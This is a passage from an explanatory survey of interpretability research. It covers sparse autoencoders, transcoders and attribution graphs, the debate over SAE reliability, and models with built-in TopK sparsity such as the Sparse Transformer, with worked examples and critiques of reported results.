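z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

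W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices and b is a learned vector. Each entry of z is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖².

Suppose an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. For the activation (3.1, 3.9), an encoder that takes dot products with these directions gives the scores 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With K = 1, the SAE keeps only the third feature, which has the highest score, and outputs 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The squared error is about 0.02. The first two features could rebuild the vector exactly, as 3.1 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1), but someone would then have to interpret two features instead of one.

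Fewer active features are easier to read but leave more out. Anthropic's SAEs control this trade-off less directly, using ReLU instead of TopK and adding a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The penalty also pushes activations below their proper values, which TopK avoids. Neither reconstruction error nor the number of active features measures whether the features make sense. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every vector perfectly with one active feature (K = 1) by storing a separate direction for each vector, but its features would be useless.

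An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how a layer computed it. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) writes the SAE's objective as f(x) ≈ x and the transcoder's as f(x) ≈ MLP(x). Researchers can therefore replace the layer with a transcoder and follow the computation through its features.

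### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues first studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They studied one with 4,096 features closely and argued from it that the typical feature was interpretable. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model.

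In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Features in the "San Francisco" group |
|---|---|---|
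| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

Readable features carried over to the larger model. Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons for an automated test much like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-2's neurons, and the features scored significantly better. Most of the features sampled also did not closely match any single neuron in an earlier layer, as 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any of them.

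Some features strongly affected the output. One fired on many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variables to division by zero. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message. When they set it to a negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. The team chose these features for their clear interpretations, so the examples show that such features exist but don't show how common they are. The researchers also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present.

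Coverage was much weaker. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Concepts were more likely to have a feature mostly if they came up often in the training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with around a billion live features, while the largest had about 12 million. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. A concept without its own feature could still be represented by a combination of others, so a missing feature doesn't show that the SAE has lost the concept.

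A month later, Gao and colleagues reported an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Their training method left only 7% of the features dead. To measure how much the SAE's reconstruction left out, they substituted it for GPT-4's activations at one layer and ran the rest of the model. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

By the usual measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. This measure compares the damage from substituting the SAE with the damage from setting the whole layer's activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor substitute scores well, so the figure based on training compute is more informative. It shows that sparsity still reduces performance when the SAE's output replaces the original activations, although GPT-4 itself is unaffected. An explanation of GPT-4 based entirely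 on these features therefore describes a much weaker model.

Gao and colleagues also tested how the SAE's size must grow with the model. With K fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. Larger SAEs generally did better on the paper's measures of feature quality, though the team ran most of these tests on GPT-2. They wrote that many randomly chosen feature activations in GPT-4 were not yet adequately monosemantic.

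### Attribution graphs and a trillion parameters

Both of those SAEs covered a single layer, so neither could show how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with cross-layer transcoders. Here a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

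The vector a_ℓ′ holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. Letting one feature write to many layers helps when a model spreads a concept over several layers, a problem the Anthropic team had named as a major obstacle in its work on Sonnet.

The researchers trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with up to 30 million features for Haiku. When transcoders replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model at once, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. It also left out tokens that the original model got wrong.

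To study a particular prompt, the researchers use a corrected version of this replacement model. They keep the attention patterns from the original run and add separate error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections force the replacement model to match the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the real mechanism.

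An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. With attention fixed, each contribution is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a later feature adds 0.8 to the later feature's input. Even short prompts can produce millions of such links. By default, the researchers remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. This still often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

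In one of their prompts, the 18-layer model has to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it outputs "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the right initial letters. "National" hardly appears. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, something the method does not explain. To check their graphs, they changed features and compared the effects with those expected from the graphs. The effects generally matched in direction and kind, with some exceptions.

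Anthropic used a graph of features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas become active first, and these lead to the answer, Austin. *ADAG* (2026), which tries to automate the reading of such graphs, reports that Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. This agreement between models from two companies makes the explanation more believable, although people interpreted both graphs by hand.

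The largest model in this line of work is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations from one layer of the model for 3 billion tokens. The activations took up about 33 terabytes, and ten machines with eight GPUs each could collect them in six hours. Goodfire trained an SAE on them and used its features to steer the model's reasoning while the model ran.

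This shows that collecting the data is feasible at a trillion parameters, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the features are good. Goodfire shows examples of features and steering but doesn't report reconstruction error, the share of dead features or a comparison with neurons. The SAE was also trained on fewer examples than the 8 billion Bricken and colleagues used for a model with 512 neurons.

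### What happens when only the model grows

These projects differed in model, layer, training method and number of features, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of model size. Two 2023 studies that didn't use SAEs come closer to isolating it.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same kind of neuron-limited classifier as Herbst and colleagues, for more than 100 features such as "is French" or "is Python code". On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the change varied a lot between features. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons, while those for parts of speech and compound words barely changed. Some features may also split as models grow. A small model might have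 one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

Individual neurons also mattered less in the largest model. Switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. A feature can therefore be easy to detect from a single neuron that the model hardly depends on.

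Gurnee and colleagues also show how a good classifier score can mislead. They found neurons that separated "social security" almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three of these neurons isolated "social security" almost perfectly, which is direct evidence of superposition in a real language model.

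Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, looked for a whole circuit in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model chooses the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% when it had to name the letter, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

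The existing tools worked at this size. Out of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, the researchers found 32 heads and 13 MLP layers that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When they ran the model on one question and copied in the activations of these 45 components from a second question, most of its performance on the second question carried over.

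Working out what the components meant was harder. The researchers focused on heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. They could compress the signals these heads use to choose a letter to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that the dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list". This still held when they changed the punctuation and removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of the mechanism was specific to the usual four letters. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute, but Chinchilla did badly on those questions anyway, so that test provides little evidence about the explanation.

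Lieberum and colleagues restricted the search to six subjects on which Chinchilla did well, and they traced mainly the last steps of the circuit. Even under these favourable conditions, finding the important components was easier than describing them in a way that held for new prompts.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

An SAE's features depend partly on chance, which is one reason to doubt that they describe a model better than heads or neurons do, as they were supposed to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. TopK SAEs varied more than older ones with ReLU and a size penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. They concluded that SAE features are one useful way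 to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that, across the models, layers and SAE designs they tested, the features that reappeared between runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The team also found that separate runs can recover the same small subspace but divide it into different features. The low overlap between runs is therefore less worrying for anyone who wants to know what information is present, though it is still a problem for treating each feature as a separate part of the model.

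Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this artificial data, but a figure of that size isn't enough to show that those SAEs found the right features.

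The objection that drew the most attention was practical. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, announced that it was giving them lower priority. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, for detecting harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

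On new datasets and jailbreaks, the linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, and the best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature did worse. Classifiers using five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones. The team had expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

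Some of the gap came from information that the SAE had lost. When the researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. An SAE that seems almost lossless on familiar data can therefore still drop information that matters on other data.

Smith and colleagues could not fully explain the failure. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE correctly had no feature for it, or Gemma may have the concept and the SAE may have missed it. This ambiguity affects any search for a missing feature, and it is one of the better arguments for building sparsity into the model. The units of a sparse model do its actual computation, so there is no reconstruction error and no second network that could have missed a concept. Two training runs may still produce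 different units, but they also produce different models, whereas two SAEs can produce conflicting descriptions of the same model.

### The replies, and where the debate stands

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier generalise, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs divide activations into sensible concepts. In his view, much of the value of interpretability comes from cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but lack the data to isolate it.

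Marks's example was a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies and partly relies on gender. A person can find the SAE features related to gender and switch them off, without needing biographies in which job and gender are unrelated. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones.

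SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods. The linear probe also benefited from this fix, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover similar problems in datasets. The DeepMind team also cited other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and suggesting hypotheses.

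By 2026, the case for SAEs had become more modest. Few of the results above support the early hope that an SAE would list a model's true concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports that a model's top prediction stays the same only about 50% of the time when cross-layer transcoders fully replace its MLP layers. SAEs and transcoders have a much better record as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test on the original model, and they can be applied to models far larger than any that researchers have trained to be sparse for interpretability. Their main weakness is that nobody knows the correct features of a large dense model, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against them. A model whose own neurons were already readable could provide known features for that check.

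## Keeping only the strongest activations: TopK models, 2025 and 2026

Building sparsity into the model itself is one way to avoid the ambiguity of missing SAE features. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues did this in *TopK Language Models* (2025) by applying the TopK operation that OpenAI had used in its autoencoders inside a language model.

### TopK in the residual stream

The models follow Meta's Llama design, with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 or 2,048 channels. After every layer except the last two, TopK keeps the 64 largest channels and sets the rest to zero, which leaves about 6% of channels active on each token at the smaller width and 3% at the larger. The last two layers stay dense because applying TopK to them makes the models worse at predicting text. In an 8-layer model, applying TopK to every layer raised perplexity from 16.1 to 19.4. Perplexity is e raised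 to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

With TopK, what one layer adds to the stream no longer stays available to later layers by default. A channel that drops out of the top 64 loses its value at that position, and later layers can use the information only if something else still carries it. TopK also makes the channels less arbitrary, because it compares them individually and rotating the stream would change which values survive. This gives researchers a reason to interpret individual channels, which they previously had only for neurons.

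Training went better when the researchers phased the limit in over the first 20% of steps. During that time each layer outputs

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(f(x))

where f is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU and α falls steadily from 1 to 0. With K = 2 and x = (3, 1, 2, 0.5), the output is (3, 1, 2, 0.5) at the start, (3, 0.5, 2, 0.25) halfway through and (3, 0, 2, 0) at the end. Each model trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, and the largest has around 1 billion parameters.

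### Two measures of selectivity

To check whether channels had become more specialised, Takahashi and colleagues used two kinds of entropy. Token entropy measures how widely a channel's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If p_d is the share of the channel's total activation that falls on token d, then

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

A channel that fires only on "work" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39.

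In the dense 24-layer model, average token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers, fell sharply around layer 6, and rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the TopK models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until the final two layers, where TopK does not apply and entropy rose.

Some of this drop follows from the constraint itself, because a channel that is nonzero on only 3% or 6% of tokens spreads its activation over fewer tokens, whatever those tokens mean. A useful control would be to apply TopK to a dense model's channels without further training and measure how far the entropy falls. The formula also assumes that activations are never negative. ReLU guarantees this in the sparse layers, but channels in an ordinary residual stream are often negative.

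Semantic entropy is meant to measure whether a channel's few tokens have anything in common, which low token entropy doesn't show. For each channel, the researchers took the tokens with high average activation and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair. They sorted the similarities into 1,000 bins, gave pairs of frequent tokens more weight, and took the entropy of the resulting histogram. The dense model scored 4.3 to 4.4 and the TopK models 3.0 to 3.7.

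Semantic entropy is flawed because it is low whenever the similarities between a channel's tokens are close to one another, even if they are all close to zero. Suppose a channel fires on "work", "job" and "labour", and each pair has a similarity of 0.6. All three pairs fall into one bin, so the entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 for a channel that fires on "work", "seven" and "river", with a similarity of 0.02 for each pair. The measure also tends to fall when a channel responds to fewer tokens, because there are fewer pairs to spread over the bins. The two entropies are good evidence that TopK channels respond to fewer tokens, but weak evidence that each channel has one meaning.

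The design has a clearer advantage for studying how a concept develops during training. Two autoencoders trained on different stages of the same model usually learn different features, whereas a TopK model keeps the same channels throughout. The team followed channel 894, which responds to the token "work". During the first thousand training steps, it responded selectively only in the lower layers, and by the end of training it did so in nearly all layers. This is a single example, but it required no extra training or matching of features between stages.

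### Does performance hold?

The results reported by Takahashi and colleagues contradict their conclusion that the TopK constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance". In the table, ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose how a passage continues. Guessing gives about 25% on both. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage.

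| 24-layer model | Perplexity on held-out text | Perplexity on Wikipedia | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2,048 channels | 9.33 | 11.73 | 64.06% | 37.49% | 38.81% |
| TopK, 2,048 channels | 11.63 | 21.98 | 32.62% | 27.90% | 35.11% |
| Dense, 1,024 channels | 11.76 | 15.99 | 56.27% | 32.11% | 31.61% |

At the same width, TopK raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63 and cut the model's lead over guessing on ARC-Easy from 39 points to less than 8. That drop is far larger than the rise in perplexity would suggest, since the dense model with half the channels has almost the same perplexity (11.76) but scores 56.27% on ARC-Easy. The damage is uneven across tasks, and the TopK model beats the narrower dense model on LAMBADA.

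The paper's other benchmarks can't show much of a loss, because the dense models could hardly do several of them. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, every model scored between 46% and 54%. On OpenBookQA, where guessing gives 25%, the dense models mostly scored below that. This makes the claim that most benchmarks barely changed less reassuring.

The tight limit on active channels may not be the main problem. In the 8-layer model with 1,024 channels, raising K from 64 to 512 lowered perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81, while the dense model reached 14.67. Most of the gap remained even when half the channels could stay active. Applying a nonlinearity to the stream after every layer may account for much of the gap. The accuracy figures from the same experiment don't help settle this, because some look like copying errors. The results for K = 8 and K = 64 are identical on all six benchmarks,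 and those for K = 128 match the dense model's exactly, although the perplexities all differ.

Extra width helps with perplexity more than with ARC-Easy. An 8-layer TopK model with 4,096 channels had a perplexity of 10.16 and scored 39.39% on ARC-Easy. A dense 8-layer model with 1,024 channels had a much worse perplexity, 14.67, but scored 50.00%. Doubling the TopK model's width to 8,192 improved neither measure further.

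*TopK Language Models* (高橋, 稲葉 and colleagues, March 2026), a Japanese-language paper by the same team, compares models of different widths. Among the 24-layer models, a TopK model with 3,072 channels had a loss of 2.246 on held-out text, compared with 2.465 for a dense model with 1,024. (The paper labels these numbers as perplexities, but e^2.465 is 11.76, the perplexity the team had reported earlier for a dense model of that size.) Although the TopK model predicted text better, it scored 47.05% on ARC-Easy, compared with the dense model's 57.37%. Its average over six benchmarks was only 1.3 points lower. Matching a dense model's loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a sparse model matches it on specific abilities.

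### Steering with one channel

To show that the channels affect the output, Takahashi and colleagues picked some with low semantic entropy and labeled each by hand after looking at the tokens that activated it most strongly. They then added a constant to one channel at every position while the model continued the opening "Once upon a time,". Constants between 5 and 30 had the most visible effects. Because they added the constant before TopK, it could also push a weaker channel out of the top 64.

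The evidence is one sample of text for each label, next to one unsteered sample about two brothers. With the "history" channel raised, the text is about what the Greeks and Romans called "primitive". With "science", it is about scientists trying to understand a changing world. The "work" text describes a huge power plant and an engine that is "being driven" over and over, which is closer to machinery than to jobs. The "number" text contains only number words mixed with "from" and colons. The Japanese paper reprints the other samples but omits this one.

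The "number" sample is the most convincing evidence that a channel has a causal effect, because a model would hardly ever continue a fairy tale that way by chance. The history and science samples are weaker evidence because the models trained on educational text and the researchers sampled the continuations at random, so an unsteered model might sometimes write about scientists too. The researchers didn't count how often steering worked, or compare it with steering another channel or putting a plain instruction in the prompt. Later, systematic tests of steering measure these things. In the 2023 codebook experiment, researchers had already counted how many texts mentioned the topic with and without steering.

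### The Sparse Transformer

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues published a smaller model with a much tighter limit, applied to neurons. Their Sparse Transformer leaves the residual stream dense and uses TopK within the MLP layers:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out contain the neurons' input and output weights. The layer's output is a sum of at most K output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. The researchers trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model has five layers and a stream of 256 channels. The models combine seven widths with K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. The width multiplier M is the number of neurons in each layer divided by 256.

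Most of the experiments use the model with M = 32 and K = 8, in which 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can fire on a token. In a test of how readable the neurons are, GPT-4o-mini described 100 of them, chosen at random, each from the text that activated it most. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate that neuron. Half of the examples did, so guessing would score 0.5.

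| Model | Description score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

This is the best-controlled comparison so far of built-in activation sparsity with dense training. It includes both a loss-matched and a width-matched baseline, and the gap between the sparse and dense models is far too large to be sampling error. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a 43% improvement over the loss-matched model. That percentage understates the difference, because the sparse neurons score 0.366 above the guessing level of 0.5 and the loss-matched dense neurons only 0.105 above it. Width alone explains little of the difference.

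The scoring still favours strong activations, as the SoLU ratings did, because the descriptions come from the strongest examples and the test sampled active examples in proportion to their strength. The team also published more detailed records for 20 random neurons, including weaker activations. One neuron fires most strongly on "lesson" in sentences where a character learns a lesson, and fires weakly on closely related phrases. Another fires on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something beautiful: a rainbow", but at a tenth of its peak strength it mostly fires on ordinary words such as "that" and "it".

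It is also unclear whether total sparsity is what matters. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small models, also trained on TinyStories, in which only the strongest neurons and attention units stay active. Their circuits became more localised and their neurons more specialised, even though overall sparsity fell.

### Eleven neurons for "eat"

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could reproduce it. When they kept 11 neurons and set all other MLP neurons to zero, the model kept 96% of the original probability. Neurons in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to". Others respond to hunger and to named characters, and neurons in the later layers promote verbs, especially "eat". When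 the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

The eleven come from a much smaller pool than the model's 40,960 neurons, because at most 40 can fire on any token. A ten-token prompt therefore involves at most 400 activations. The attention heads also kept running, so the circuit doesn't explain how information about Jack's hunger reached the end of the sentence.

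The team defines the circuit's "faithfulness" as the share of probability it keeps, which measures only whether the circuit is sufficient. A second ratio, the share of probability left after removing the circuit from the full model, measures how much the model depends on it. The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts, looking for circuits of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability. They found such circuits for all but one prompt, and the median size, including "eat", was 12 neurons. In some examples, the two ratios differ widely.

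| Next word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability kept by the circuit alone | Probability left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "eat" | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| "better" (after hot soup) | 10 | 97% | 4% |
| "treasure" (on a pirate's map) | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| "mirror" (after brushing her hair) | 3 | 96% | 91% |
| "door" (after putting on shoes) | 49 | 95% | 2% |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but they are hardly necessary. The model evidently has other ways of predicting the word that the three-neuron circuit leaves out. Judged by the first ratio alone, this would be the neatest circuit in the set.

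The researchers also tested each circuit on the same prompt they had used to find it, and they chose prompts where the model gave one next word a probability of at least 80%. The results show that small sufficient circuits are common for confident predictions in this model, but not that the 11 neurons for "eat" would also be enough to predict that word in another story about a hungry character.

### How much width does sparsity cost?

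The 35 models let Korznikov and colleagues estimate how width and sparsity affect the loss. Their best fit was

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

For the main model, 32^(−0.038) is 0.877 and 8^(−0.015) is 0.969, so the predicted loss is 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 = 1.44. The measured loss was 1.466.

To keep the loss constant while lowering K, the width M must grow in proportion to K^(−0.015/0.038), or about K^(−0.4). Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 8^0.4 = 2.3 times the width. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models could be very sparse without losing performance, because mixture-of-experts designs already add width with little extra compute.

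The factor of 2.3 comes from comparing two sparse models. The difference from an ordinary dense model is larger. The dense model with the same loss as the main Sparse Transformer has M = 4, so the sparse model's MLPs are eight times as wide, with about 21 million parameters instead of 2.6 million.

The estimate is also imprecise. At M = 32, the formula predicts that going from K = 64 to K = 8 raises the loss by about 0.044, but its error for the main model is 0.025, more than half of that increase. Moving the two exponents to opposite ends of their 95% intervals gives a width factor between 1.9 and 3.0. All 35 models used the same random seed, so it is unknown how much the losses would vary between training runs.

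Extending the formula to large models is harder still. It has no term for depth, stream width or the amount of data, since these were the same in every run. It also has no lower limit, so it implies that a wide enough MLP would bring the loss close to zero, which is impossible because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Very wide, sparse layers waste neurons. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons almost never fired, even though the researchers regularly reset inactive ones during training. Doubling the width to M = 64 raised that share to 22.9%. Children's stories also contain few of the rare concepts for which a model of general text would most need the extra neurons. The formula predicts only loss, and the team measured description scores for only one sparse model, so nobody has shown how readability changes across the 35 combinations.

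A scaling law from larger models looks quite different. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, applied TopK to the inputs of every matrix multiplication, in attention as well as the MLP layers, and trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters. With N parameters and a share S of inputs set to zero, they found

L = 1.86 + A(S) / N^0.10, where A(S) = 0.01 + 1.89 · exp(0.05 / (1 − S))

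A loss of 1.86 remains however large the model gets. Sparsity also raises the loss at an accelerating rate. A(S) is 2.00 for a dense model, 2.10 when half the inputs are zero, 3.13 at 90% and 5.15 at 95%. The formula gives an implausibly high loss at the Sparse Transformer's 99.9%, so it doesn't apply to that design, which restricts only the MLP neurons and compensates with width. But it does show that loss may rise steeply with sparsity elsewhere even if it follows a gentle power law in one small model.

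Wang and colleagues point out that the gap between sparse and dense models shrinks as models grow, and that a large enough sparse model would match a dense one. In their formula, the gap is proportional to 1/N^0.10, where N is the number of parameters, so halving the gap takes roughly 1,000 (2^10) times as many parameters. They recommend moderate sparsity. Models with about 40% of inputs at zero matched dense ones of the same size.

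### Larger TopK models that nobody has read

Two further designs show that larger models can have sparse activations with little or no loss of quality, though their developers mainly wanted speed. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues at Google, 2025) rebuilt the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 so that about 8% of its MLP neurons fire on each token. The rebuilt model nearly matched the original on standard benchmarks after training on the same 2 trillion tokens. In shorter training runs, adding TopK alone to Gemma's MLP layers had greatly reduced quality. The successful version uses about half of the stream's channels to select which neurons fire and the other half to help determine how strongly. The researchers designed this split to save computation and were surprised that it also improved quality.

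For each token, 8% of this model's neurons are active, which is 1,106 per layer and nearly 29,000 across its 26 layers. The Sparse Transformer has a total of 40 active neurons per token. You et al. did not test whether the neurons were readable, and we can't assume that the Sparse Transformer's description scores apply to a model with hundreds of times as many active neurons.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, combined a very tight limit with larger models. Each MLP layer consists of parallel blocks, and a small gating network picks eight single neurons in each block. If neuron i gets the gating weight g_i, it contributes

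g_i · (w_in · x) · w_out

to the output. There is no activation function, so once the gating network has chosen the neurons, the block is just a linear map. Adding ReLU made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, raising its perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, the design did well against dense and mixture-of-experts layers given the same training compute, even though the largest models used less than 0.1% of their MLP parameters on each token. This comparison allows the sparse models to have many more parameters in total.

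Schug studied readability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The chosen neurons and their weights form a fingerprint of how a layer processed a token, which can be used to find tokens processed in similar ways. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and the name "Max" matched other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no obvious connection to it. Schug also tested sentences such as "The turtle was slow" by copying the fingerprint from a prompt about one noun into a prompt about another. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the first noun's adjective, most of all when the fingerprint was copied at every layer. The study has no description scores and no dense model for comparison, so whether eight neurons per block would be readable at 4 billion parameters is unknown.

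### Known neurons as a test for autoencoders

The Sparse Transformer may be most useful for checking other interpretability methods, because each of its MLP layers is built to output a sum of at most eight known vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the middle MLP layer and a transcoder on the same layer, giving both the correct number of features (8,192) and the correct K. For each neuron in the layer, they found the learned direction most similar to the neuron's output weights. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, because the comparison takes the best match among 8,192 candidates for each neuron.

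The SAE learned directions noticeably different from the real neurons, even though it could have represented those neurons exactly and its reconstruction error was under 4% of the variance. The earlier finding on artificial data, that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, therefore also holds for a model trained on language.

The comparison favours the transcoder in one way, because it has the same structure as the layer it was copying. To test whether this explained the result, the team repeated the experiment with the wrong K and with two other kinds of sparsity. The transcoder did better every time, for example scoring 0.661 against 0.378 with K = 4. These variants still resemble the real layer fairly closely, though. An ordinary dense layer is not a sum of eight vectors, so the transcoder's advantage could differ in size there.

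The last experiment tested whether compressing the same layer would produce polysemantic neurons. The researchers trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons, an eighth of the original number, to copy the sparse layer's outputs. For each dense neuron, they measured how strongly each sparse neuron tended to be active when the dense one was. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total association for a typical dense neuron, and a typical sparse neuron was linked mainly to about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, including one that promotes words for body parts after "own" and one that promotes expressions of time after "upon".

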